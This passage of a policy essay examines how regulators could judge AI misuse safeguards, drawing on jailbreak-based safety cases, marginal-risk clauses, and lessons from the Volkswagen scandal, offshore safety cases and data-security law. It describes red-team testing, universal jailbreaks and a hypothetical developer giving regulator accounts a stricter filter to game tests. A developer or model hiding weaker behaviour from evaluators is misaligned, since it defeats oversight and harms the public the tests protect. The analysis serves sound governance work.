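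*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a model that is dangerous without its safeguards. It focuses on novices with less than $30,000 and measures the time attackers lose to the safeguards rather than their chance of bypassing them. Experts first estimate how many novices try each year, how long they are willing to keep going, and how their chance of success grows with time, both with an unprotected model and with no AI. Testers then attack the safeguards, and the developer adds the time the testers needed to the time an attacker would need.

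Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 60 weeks of work to reach a 5% chance of success without AI, and 30 weeks with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes 20 weeks, he needs 50 in total, so the model still saves him ten. If it takes 40 weeks, he needs 70 and would be better off without the model. The number of hours it takes to get past safeguards in a test should therefore be compared with the time the model would save an attacker. The same number might be enough for one model but not for another that saves the attacker more time.

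The method also has a sensible way to include account bans. Clymer and colleagues would tell testers when they would have lost their account but let them continue, then add the time an attacker needs to get a new one, as determined by a separate team.

After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak removed all protection, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to prepare an attack. On those assumptions, a developer that fixed the student's jailbreak within a month would stay within its target. But the three-month figure depends on example settings, and Clymer and colleagues have no solution for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which probably include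 some cyberattacks.

The estimates that go into a safety case are as uncertain as before. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and suggest compensating with cautious assumptions, though they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The argument can also fail because it omits something. If testers try only the route to a weapon that the experts thought of, and an attacker takes another, the result will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

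A strict limit makes this worse. Buhl and colleagues' example of an unacceptable risk is a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If there were 200 attempts a year, the gain were 0.5 percentage points and every successful attack were that deadly, the bypass rate would have to be below 1 in 10 million. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to make about 30 million independent attempts and have them all fail. In practice, the developer would have to rely on experts' opinion that attempts are rare or that the model hardly helps.

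Critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Reviewers need expertise and have to use judgment, and that judgment makes it easier for them to favour a company. Since the documents may be long, technical and partly secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator has been too lenient.

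The Model Report that the EU's Code requires already comes close to a safety case. The AI Office could make these reports more useful by asking each provider to state its estimate for every factor in the formula and to recalculate the risk with pessimistic values. Officials could then see if one provider had assumed 20 attempts a year and another 2,000, though this wouldn't make the estimates reliable.

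### When a rival is already less safe

A developer can also make its remaining risk look smaller by changing the point of comparison. Companies often judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines. One is a world without modern AI, for example with only the technology of 2023. The other includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies aren't consistent about which baseline they use.

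Marginal-risk clauses use the second baseline. They let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's model already poses the risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is plausible, because if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's chatbot for $58, a strict filter may inconvenience biology students without stopping him.

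But the clause can excuse every company at once. Suppose Alder and Birch both release models with no working safeguards, and all 200 attackers use one or the other, which raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Together the two models cause one extra successful attack a year, but each company's marginal risk is zero because attackers could have used the other company's model instead.

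Small increases in risk also add up. If ten models in a row each add 0.02 attacks a year to what the last one made possible, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total increase is 0.2 attacks a year. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is not enough of a reduction to make an unacceptable risk of catastrophe acceptable.

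GovAI adds the practical objection that a company can't easily measure what a competitor's model can do or be confident that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, so the company may lower its own protection by mistake. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do.

CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* that the AI Office discussed these clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. The Office told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade outlet Digital Magazin reports stricter conditions on evidence and procedure, and writes that a provider would have to document which rival model it was using as a reference. CADE's account doesn't include that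 requirement, so it may be the outlet's own interpretation.

"Exceptional" needs a definition. FAR.AI's tests that same month found large differences between leading models, so almost any developer with good safeguards could already point to a rival with worse ones. If that were enough, the exception would always be available. The AI Office could require proof that attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, and end the exception when the rival improves. Better still, it could also make providers report their risk against a fixed baseline without modern AI, so that the total risk stayed visible.

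California's SB 53 has no comparable restriction, so a developer that writes a marginal-risk clause into its framework can use that clause and still be following its framework.

### What the developer has to answer for

The two targets assign responsibility differently. The table assumes that the safeguard target is a fixed test score and that the harm target uses a baseline without modern AI.

| What happens | Under a safeguard target | Under a residual-harm target |
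|---|---|---|
| A new version is twice as useful to attackers | The developer passes if the score is unchanged | It has to halve the bypass rate or reduce the risk in another way |
| The number of attempts doubles | Its duty doesn't change | It has to reduce the risk, though it did nothing wrong |
| It removes dangerous knowledge from the model | It still has to pass the test | The improvement counts in full |
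| It takes six months to fix a public jailbreak | It fails only if someone retests the model | It may exceed the limit because attackers had so long to use it |

The best argument for targeting the safeguard is that it holds a developer responsible for something it controls. Birch can hire better testers and build a better filter, but it can't control how many people want to make weapons or how well hospitals would treat the victims. An inspector can also repeat an attack on the safeguard, but nobody can rerun a year to see how many attacks the model caused. The drawback is that the regulator, which usually knows less about the model than the developer does, has to notice when the model has become more useful to attackers and raise the pass mark.

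The best argument for targeting the remaining harm is that it gives the developer a reason to use its knowledge. The developer can choose whichever measure reduces the risk at the lowest cost, including vetting users or leaving dangerous material out of training. It also has to consider how many people use the model, since a model with 100 million users will probably attract more attackers than one with 100,000, even though both could pass a safeguard target with the same score.

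Taken literally, though, the harm target makes the developer responsible for events outside the company. Clymer and colleagues point out that better defences in society, such as more secure infrastructure, also reduce the expected damage. A developer could then claim credit for a government's new vaccine programme, or exceed the limit because the government cancelled it. A law could avoid this by setting official values for the number of attempts and the severity, revised every year or two, and holding the developer responsible only for the chance of bypass and the added chance of success.

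With those two values fixed, a limit on harm becomes a bypass limit that tightens as the model gets more capable, as in the first table. The regulator would still need to estimate how much a model helps attackers, and the biology trial shows how hard that is. The regulator could start with a few broad capability tiers, set a stricter safeguard test for each higher tier, and accept a safety case from a developer that had found a better way to reduce the risk. Developers would have to report any sign that their model had moved up a tier, since they would normally know first.

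## How have process rules and outcome rules worked in other industries?

Process rules have cut toxic pollution and probably some food poisoning, but firms can comply through paperwork alone if nobody competent checks their plans. Outcome rules have worked where the test closely resembled the danger, but not where the standard was vague or the product could detect that it was being tested. There is no strong evidence that either kind of rule works for rare disasters, which are the closest match to a biological attack.

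### Food safety plans

The food-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer use as a case study rely on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company that makes apple juice, for example, lists the hazards, such as dangerous E. coli bacteria on the fruit. It then picks the step that will kill them, usually pasteurisation, and sets limits for that step, such as a minimum temperature and time. Staff log the temperature and follow the plan's instructions for any batch that was too cool. The company also has to check that the plan works and keep records for inspectors.

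The government checks some foods more closely than others. The Department of Agriculture has inspectors present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers juice, visits plants only occasionally.

Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett as evidence that these plans reduce illness. The study is about the FDA's juice rule, which requires both a plan and a treatment that cuts the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000. Companies can choose between heat, ultraviolet light and other methods. A fall in illness after the rule therefore can't show how much the planning contributed and how much the required microbe reduction did.

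The number is practical because a laboratory can add harmless bacteria to the juice, treat it and count the survivors. It can expect much the same result next month because bacteria don't deliberately adapt to the treatment.

### Chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The United States responded over the following years with planning rules for its chemical plants. Under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, a plant that holds large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must work out its worst plausible release, list its recent accidents, run a prevention programme and send the government a summary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) separately requires a hazard study of each dangerous process, updated at least every five years. The plant audits its own compliance at least every three years, and government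 inspectors can visit.

The industry also had its own programme, Responsible Care. Coglianese and Nash (2006) write that it requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell neighbours about the risks and plans. It doesn't require any particular technology or level of performance.

In a 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. They found no evidence that membership sped up environmental improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms can therefore sign up to a sensible list of management duties without doing better than firms that haven't. The study doesn't show that OSHA's rule failed too, because King and Lenox measured pollution rather than accidents, and Responsible Care had no inspectors with legal powers.

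The legal duties have also failed badly at times. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, which OSHA's rule covered. After investigating, the US Chemical Safety Board told OSHA to carry out more planned, thorough inspections. A separate panel found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. The National Academies similarly say that in offshore drilling, reducing injuries in everyday jobs may have little effect on the chance of an explosion.

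AI developers could make BP's mistake. A company might report that jailbreaks succeed less often across all harmful topics combined, while its biological safeguards stay as weak as before. It would still comply with a process rule that required it to "monitor safeguard performance." The rule would have to name the fields the developer must monitor.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that Britain replace its detailed technical rules with an approach modelled on Norway's. The operator of each installation must now write a safety case and, before starting work, show the Health and Safety Executive that its plans are based on rigorous risk analysis.

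According to the National Academies, an operator complies if its analysis is good and it follows its plan. An accident isn't by itself a breach, though it may lead the regulator to investigate whether the operator met those requirements. The EU's Code treats a newly discovered jailbreak in much the same way.

The British system needs a lot of expertise. When the National Academies wrote their report, the regulator's offshore division had about 125 people, including specialists in wells, electrical control and human error, for about 320 installations. These specialists scrutinise a plan and work with the operator to improve it. Offshore workers also have a formal role in developing and reviewing safety rules, which gives the regulator another source of information about what happens when inspectors are absent.

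It is hard to tell whether safety cases have prevented disasters. Britain hasn't had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But suppose one would have happened every 30 years on average under the old rules. Even if safety cases changed nothing, Britain would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding such a disaster in the 33 years since they became compulsory in 1993. It would take 90 years for that chance to fall to 5%. North Sea production has also fallen far below its peak, which probably reduced the risk regardless of the rules.

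The United States introduced its own planning rule for offshore operators after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. It requires them to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train staff and investigate incidents. At first, operators could audit themselves. The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, found that operators were more interested in documenting their programmes than in applying them. Many adopted a standard programme instead of writing one for their own operations.

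The bureau then required outside audits. It couldn't accredit the auditors itself, so it gave that job to a centre run by the oil industry's trade association. The bureau's own inspectors mostly made visits of a few hours and worked through a checklist of technical items. An inspector can learn fairly quickly to check whether a valve is there and works, but needs a much deeper knowledge of drilling to judge whether an operator has found all its significant hazards.

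Regulators disagree about how to prevent empty plans. The American pipeline regulator began with flexible planning rules and has added detail over time, partly because it was worried about some operators' safety records. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept their rules short because they fear too much direction would make operators take less responsibility. The British approach depends on experts who can tell a good short plan from a bad one. A new AI regulator without such experts would do better to start with more detailed rules, at least on what developers must test and record.

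### Bennear's study of pollution plans

The best statistical evidence for process rules comes from laws on toxic chemicals, because thousands of factories release these chemicals every year and researchers can compare the amounts. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. The laws didn't require particular equipment or set targets for cutting releases.

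Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. She compared changes at plants that were required to plan with changes at plants that weren't. To see why she needed both groups, suppose releases fall from 100,000 to 70,000 pounds at a plant in a state that requires planning, and from 100,000 to 80,000 at a similar plant elsewhere. Something other than the law, such as cheaper substitutes, probably explains 20,000 pounds of the drop at each plant, so only the remaining 10,000 pounds at the first plant can be attributed to the law.

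Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut waste at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. This supports process rules, since a law that required only planning seems to have changed what plants did.

The comparison has some weaknesses. A state concerned enough about pollution to pass such a law may also put pressure on factories in other ways, which would make the law look more effective than it was. Pounds of chemicals are a rough measure of danger, because a pound of one substance can do far more harm than a pound of another. Plants also report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold can disappear from the figures while still polluting.

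Self-reporting causes another problem. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects someone to check its figures may start reporting pollution it used to leave out. Similarly, if a law made developers look harder for jailbreaks, the number reported might double in the first year even if the safeguards had improved.

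The factories' reasons for acting on their plans matter more for AI. A factory that plans how to use less solvent may end up buying less of it, so the plan can pay for itself. Easy savings also run out. A factory can fix a leaking pipe only once, so a law that works by drawing attention to cheap improvements may do less in its tenth year than in its first. Better misuse safeguards take computing power and staff time, and may annoy customers by refusing harmless requests, so a developer has less to gain from acting on its plan than the factories did.

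### New Zealand's leaky homes

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building instructions with a code based on performance. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted design, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would meet the code.

Many of the houses built over the next decade had narrow eaves, untreated timber and plaster-like cladding fixed close to the frame. Rain got behind the cladding, couldn't dry out and rotted the wood. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of around NZ$11 billion.

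Citing Peter May's 2003 study of the case, the National Academies explain that enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that regulators struggled to ensure that buildings met them. The vagueness was a bigger problem because rot may take years to show in a wall that looks dry at inspection, so certifiers had to predict how unfamiliar designs would perform. In 2004, New Zealand passed a new Building Act that introduced licences for builders and closer supervision of the bodies that approve their work.

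The phrase "sufficiently robust" in the EU's Code is about as vague as "undue dampness". Unlike the New Zealand certifiers, the AI Office doesn't have to wait ten years for rain to expose a failure, because it can hire people to attack a safeguard before or soon after release. But those attacks only help if officials have some idea of what result would be bad enough to act on.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

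Exhaust limits are precise outcome rules. The limit is a number, instruments can measure the gas accurately, and a laboratory can run the same test on every car. Volkswagen still evaded the limit for years by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the official test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect that a car was on rollers in a laboratory, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

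The official laboratory test didn't expose Volkswagen's cheating. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than they had in the laboratory. Regulators investigated, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software it used to cheat. The EU has since added on-road tests.

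This was a failure of the test procedure more than of the limit, since a good limit and a good instrument allowed the researchers to prove the fraud. An AI developer could try something similar by applying a stricter filter to accounts it knew belonged to the regulator. Cheating this way would be easier than in a car, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can see who is using it. Testers could guard against this by buying some ordinary accounts under other names and comparing the results.

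Most firms that game a rule do it less dramatically than Volkswagen did. The National Academies warn of "teaching to the test", where a firm satisfies the measure without fixing the problem behind it. They also warn that firms may manipulate data they collect about themselves. They suggest regulators also watch measures that aren't in the rule. For safeguards, these could include jailbreaks reported by outsiders and the number of accounts closed for weapons-related requests.

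### A medicine bottle that children can't open

The American requirement for child-resistant packaging is an outcome rule that seems to have worked. Since the 1970s, regulators have required most prescription medicines to come in packaging that passes a test with small children, but manufacturers can use any design that passes. Children of about three and a half to four get five minutes to open the package. If they fail, an adult shows them how, and they get another five minutes. The packaging passes only if at least 80% of the children still haven't opened it. This is unusually close to a jailbreak test, because people try to defeat a barrier within a time limit.

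Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that runs the programme, estimated in 1996 that the packaging had cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription medicines by up to 45%, or about 24 deaths a year. The economist Kip Viscusi had argued in 1984 that safety caps made parents less careful, and he found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to the caps. Rodgers looked at deaths and had more years of data, so his estimate is probably the better guide to whether the rule saved lives.

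The rule had one serious fault, which regulators later corrected: it tested whether adults could open the packaging, but on the wrong adults. Child-resistant packaging can be very hard to open, especially for people with arthritis. The original test used adults aged 18 to 45, who are less likely than older people to have arthritis or take many medicines. Some older people left the caps off. In 1995 the regulator switched to testing adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90% of whom must be able to open and close the package. A jailbreak test that measured wrongful refusals across all chatbot users would repeat the original mistake, because the people most affected would be biologists.

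AI safeguards differ from child-resistant packaging in two ways that limit the comparison. Attackers can improve their methods and share them online, whereas four-year-olds in 2026 are about as good at opening bottles as four-year-olds were in 1976. The second difference is that Rodgers could check the packaging test against actual poisonings, because hospitals and coroners record them. Nobody has a comparable record to show whether a model that withstands 100 hours of attack leads to fewer biological attacks than one that withstands ten.

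### Which conditions do misuse safeguards meet?

The cases suggest five conditions. The first two matter mainly for outcome rules and the others mainly for process rules.

| Condition | Where it made a difference | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure the result soon enough to act | Bacteria in juice, but not damp in a new wall | Partly met: testers can time a jailbreak but can't count the attacks prevented |
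| The test matches real use, and the firm can't prepare for it | Medicine bottles, but not Volkswagen's cars | Met only with secret questions, ordinary accounts and skilled attackers |
| Inspectors can tell a good plan from a bad one | British offshore specialists, but not American checklist inspectors | Not yet met in most places |
| Firms know things that the regulator doesn't | Chemical plants and oil platforms | Clearly met |
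| Firms have a reason to use what they know | Factories that save money on chemicals | Weakly met |

The shortage of inspectors looks easier to fix than the other gaps. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a team much smaller than Britain's offshore division could read every report and talk to every developer. But the team would have to work quickly, because a developer may release a new model every few months and change its filters in between, whereas an offshore platform may operate under broadly the same plan for years. It would also compete for staff with the companies it supervises.

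Regulators also don't need to know as much as developers do to judge their safety practices. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent these practices and that regulators, despite limited expertise, are better at judging them than at writing detailed rules. This seems right for safeguards. An official who couldn't design a filter could still notice that the developer never tested it in Spanish, or that the testers had only a day to work on it.

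The same paper also assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which is the larger obstacle for a process rule. An oil company whose platform explodes loses workers, equipment and years of income. A juice company that poisons its customers may never win them back. If someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, investigators may not find out which chatbot, and most of the harm falls on strangers. Developers worry about scandal and lawsuits, and many of their employees care about preventing harm. But a manager who has to choose between a launch date and another month of testing feels the effects of a delay immediately.

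Process rules for safeguards therefore need more outside pressure than the pollution-planning laws did. The National Academies advise regulators who choose planning rules to consider whether they can enforce them, through audits and field inspections, and how they can help firms adapt. A modest outcome rule also adds pressure. The juice rule requires both a plan and a 100,000-fold cut in bacteria, so a well-written plan that doesn't achieve that cut doesn't comply. For AI, a low minimum for jailbreak resistance could add the same kind of pressure without having to measure the whole risk.

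### Leashes and empty plans

Coglianese and Crum, by contrast, argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road because both assume that somebody knows the route in advance. A fixed rule can also miss the problem it was written for, they argue. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable may not stop a model from discriminating, because the model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. They prefer flexible oversight, which they compare to a leash. It leaves room to explore, but it protects other people only while somebody keeps supervising.

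The leash that Coglianese and Crum propose is a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. A developer would document what its system is for and how it could fail or do harm, and set procedures that its engineers must follow. The law could require adversarial testing during training and let regulators or outside auditors see the records. Coglianese and Crum would tighten oversight of systems that could do more harm or have already caused trouble, through more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or a requirement that the regulator approve the developer's plan.

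They illustrate the benefit with a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the human driver wasn't watching the road. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, but a reviewer reading the plan before the crash would have seen dozens of possible gaps and might have picked a different one.

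A company can follow process rules without letting them affect its decisions. It can hold the meetings, fill in the risk register and commission an easy test, then release the model as it had always planned. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may just "go through the motions" and that good results are never guaranteed. They respond that the regulator has to keep overseeing the firms, with audits by its own staff or third parties, and that the law must specify what information the auditors get.

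That answer addresses paper compliance when the records are missing or obviously copied. It works less well for Birch, the invented developer that kept all of its weak promises, because an auditor would need a standard for judging the promises themselves. A low minimum for jailbreak resistance would provide one, and Birch's safeguards, which its own staff broke in five hours, might well fall below it.

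The two studies cited for the success of process rules don't settle the matter either. One covers toxic releases and the other covers juice, and nobody was trying to defeat the controls in either case. A factory's plan to use less solvent keeps working as long as the factory follows it, but a developer can follow its plan perfectly and an outsider may still find a new way to defeat the safeguard. An auditor would therefore have to attack the safeguard as well as read the developer's records.

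## How does data protection law judge security that sometimes fails?

A company that stores personal data has to defend it against people who keep looking for a way in, much as an AI developer has to defend a model against jailbreaks. European data protection law requires the company to show that its security was good enough for the risk, and a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that the company broke the law. Regulators have gradually worked out which basic measures a company must include. American regulators have built up a similar list under a much vaguer statute.

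### Security "appropriate to the risk"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data. Its *Article 32 Security of processing* requires technical and organisational measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". An organisation has to consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, what it uses the data for, and how likely and how severe harm to people would be. The article mentions encryption and regular testing, but it doesn't set a maximum number of leaks or a minimum time that a system must hold out against hackers.

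A tennis club that keeps 200 email addresses can probably comply with Article 32 by using decent passwords and up-to-date software, but a hospital that protected a million medical records the same way would probably violate it. Fines for violations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The hack of the Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 news media revealed that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The hack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for about €510 because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency had neglected its security. She could hardly have proved this, since the agency held most of the evidence.

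On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a hack isn't enough by itself to show that the security was inadequate. The judges read Article 32 as setting up a system to manage risk rather than eliminate it. They also pointed out that the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that their measures are appropriate, which would make no sense if organisations had to prevent every leak.

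A hack is evidence of poor security, but not proof of it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 hypothetical organisations have poor security, and that in one year hackers get into 10% of those and 2% of the rest. The 20 organisations with poor security would be more than half of the victims, but the other 16 would have good security. A regulator that fined all 36 would be punishing 16 organisations that had done nothing wrong.

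Courts therefore have to examine the security itself, in two stages. They identify how likely a leak was and how much harm it could do, and then ask whether the measures suited that risk, given the state of the art and the cost. The organisation has some discretion, but the court has to look at how it applied its measures and what practical effect they had, as well as what it planned to do. An excellent security policy that the staff ignored wouldn't satisfy Article 32.

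The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges reasoned that this burden encourages organisations to do everything they can to prevent leaks, and that victims' right to compensation would lose much of its effect if they had to prove the measures were inappropriate. A favourable expert's report is not enough on its own, because the court has to make its own assessment.

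The agency can't automatically avoid liability by blaming the hackers either. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the agency may have to compensate people who suffered damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The judges left it to the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency's security had been appropriate.

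The judgment was about compensation. A GDPR fine also requires that the violation was intentional or negligent, as the same court had ruled nine days earlier in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen. Regulators can also leave a violation unpunished if the organisation has already taken the necessary measures itself, according to a ruling summarised in MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs not always required to fine for GDPR breaches* (2024).

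### Wyndham and the missing firewalls

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In 2005, the FTC began using this ban against companies with poor cybersecurity. It had brought more than 50 such cases by August 2015, according to the law firm Wiley's note *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Most ended in settlements, so judges rarely ruled on what the law required.

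The hotel group Wyndham went to court instead. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking card details from more than 619,000 customers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of which security measures the law required.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice of what security the law required. The Federal Trade Commission Act calls for a cost-benefit analysis, in which a company compares the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases but said a company isn't entitled to a rule precise enough to remove them all.

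Wyndham was poorly placed to make the argument, because its alleged failings weren't borderline. The FTC alleged that it had no firewalls, which control the traffic between networks, at critical points. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", after the company that developed the software. After the first attack, Wyndham allegedly didn't monitor its network for the hackers' malware, which they used again. The judges thought that after the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a court could rule against it. They held that the FTC can use the ban on unfair practices against poor cybersecurity and that Wyndham had fair notice, but they didn't rule on whether its security was unfair.

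### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested for cancer. Someone had broken company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, and the program exposed a file with the details of 9,300 people. The FTC (2016) found that LabMD had no system for detecting intruders, didn't monitor the traffic crossing its firewalls, gave its staff almost no security training and never deleted any patient data. It ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect that information.

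In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but didn't see how a court could enforce the order. They imagined a hearing at which the FTC complains that LabMD's new programme lacks some measure, "x". The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme needs x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. Since the order doesn't mention x, the judge can't tell which expert is right, and the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge told LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the company. A violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day, so it needed to know what the order required.

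The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Wyndham's case was about whether a broad statute gave enough warning for the FTC to challenge the company's past conduct, while LabMD's was about an order that it could be punished for disobeying. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. Even so, *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, argues that the LabMD decision added to the confusion about how far the FTC's authority extends.

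The FTC then made its orders more detailed. Andrew Smith, who headed its consumer protection bureau, said in January 2020 that the previous year's orders still required a general security programme but also listed specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing security updates. A senior manager had to certify compliance every year, and outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions. If a company under one of these orders skips its yearly training, the FTC doesn't need an expert to prove the violation.

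### How British Airways earned a £20 million fine

In October 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined British Airways £20 million under the GDPR, which still applied in Britain. Two years earlier an attacker had entered the airline's network with the login details of a supplier's employee and changed the airline's website so that it also sent customers' card details to the attacker. The attack affected about 430,000 customers and staff, and the airline learned of it only when an outsider alerted it more than two months later.

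The ICO based the fine on specific failings. The airline hadn't required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for the login the attacker used. It hadn't limited accounts to the systems their users needed, or tested its systems rigorously enough with simulated attacks. The attacker also found an administrator's password in a plain text file, and card details that a forgotten test feature had been storing in readable form. According to the ICO, the airline could have fixed these problems without excessive cost or technical difficulty, and some of the tools it needed came with software it already had.

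Most of these problems were already well known by then. The Third Circuit's Wyndham decision included a table comparing the FTC's allegations against Wyndham with those in its 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a card-payment company. Both complaints cited card data in a vulnerable format, weak passwords, poor barriers between computers and poor monitoring. The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD also covered staff training, outdated operating systems and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in.

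That complaint also mentioned two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity), but only as one of several measures LabMD could have used. Seven years later, the lack of two-factor authentication helped justify a £20 million fine. A measure can start as good practice, become cheap and common, and eventually be something a company is negligent to leave out.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators, and its *One Stop Shop Case Digest* (2024) collects their decisions on security after data breaches. Many of those decisions cite national guidance. Most regulators have since updated their guidance, so the digest links to the current versions to show the state of the art.

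Lists of basic measures need this updating because they can also contain bad advice. The LabMD complaint criticised the company for not making employees change their passwords periodically. In 2017 the US standards agency advised against such requirements because people tend to choose weaker passwords when they have to keep changing them.

Hindsight can also distort the list, because an investigator who arrives after a hack will find plenty of faults, including some unrelated to the hack. LabMD's unsupported operating systems, for instance, were a weakness, but they don't explain how LimeWire got onto the billing manager's computer.

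### Judging the student's jailbreak the same way

Article 32 protects personal data, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak that gives someone help with weapons. But the AI Office could use its method to decide whether a safeguard was "sufficiently robust" under the EU's Code. In the case of the student who found a universal jailbreak a month after release, the Office would ask how dangerous the model was without its safeguards, then whether the developer's measures were appropriate to that danger.

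The jailbreak alone would be weaker evidence of carelessness than a hack is. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a successful jailbreak does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The regulator would learn more from how much work the jailbreak took the student and what the developer had done beforehand to prevent it.

Some failings would be hard to excuse on any reading of "appropriate":

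| Failing in data security | Closest failing in a misuse safeguard |
|---|---|
| Wyndham allegedly had no firewall at critical points | The developer's own tests show that the model can help with weapons, but it releases the model without a filter or any equivalent |
| A hotel used the software developer's name as its password | A jailbreak that anyone can find online works on the new model |
| Wyndham allegedly didn't look for malware from the first attack | Someone reports a jailbreak, and the same one still works a month later |
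| British Airways didn't test its systems rigorously | No skilled tester attacked the safeguards before release |
| British Airways gave accounts more access than their users needed | Any customer can use a version with weaker safeguards meant for vetted laboratories |

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which rules out known and easily discovered jailbreaks, already covers the failing in the second row. Companies can avoid all five failings fairly cheaply, and a regulator can check for them without choosing a number of hours.

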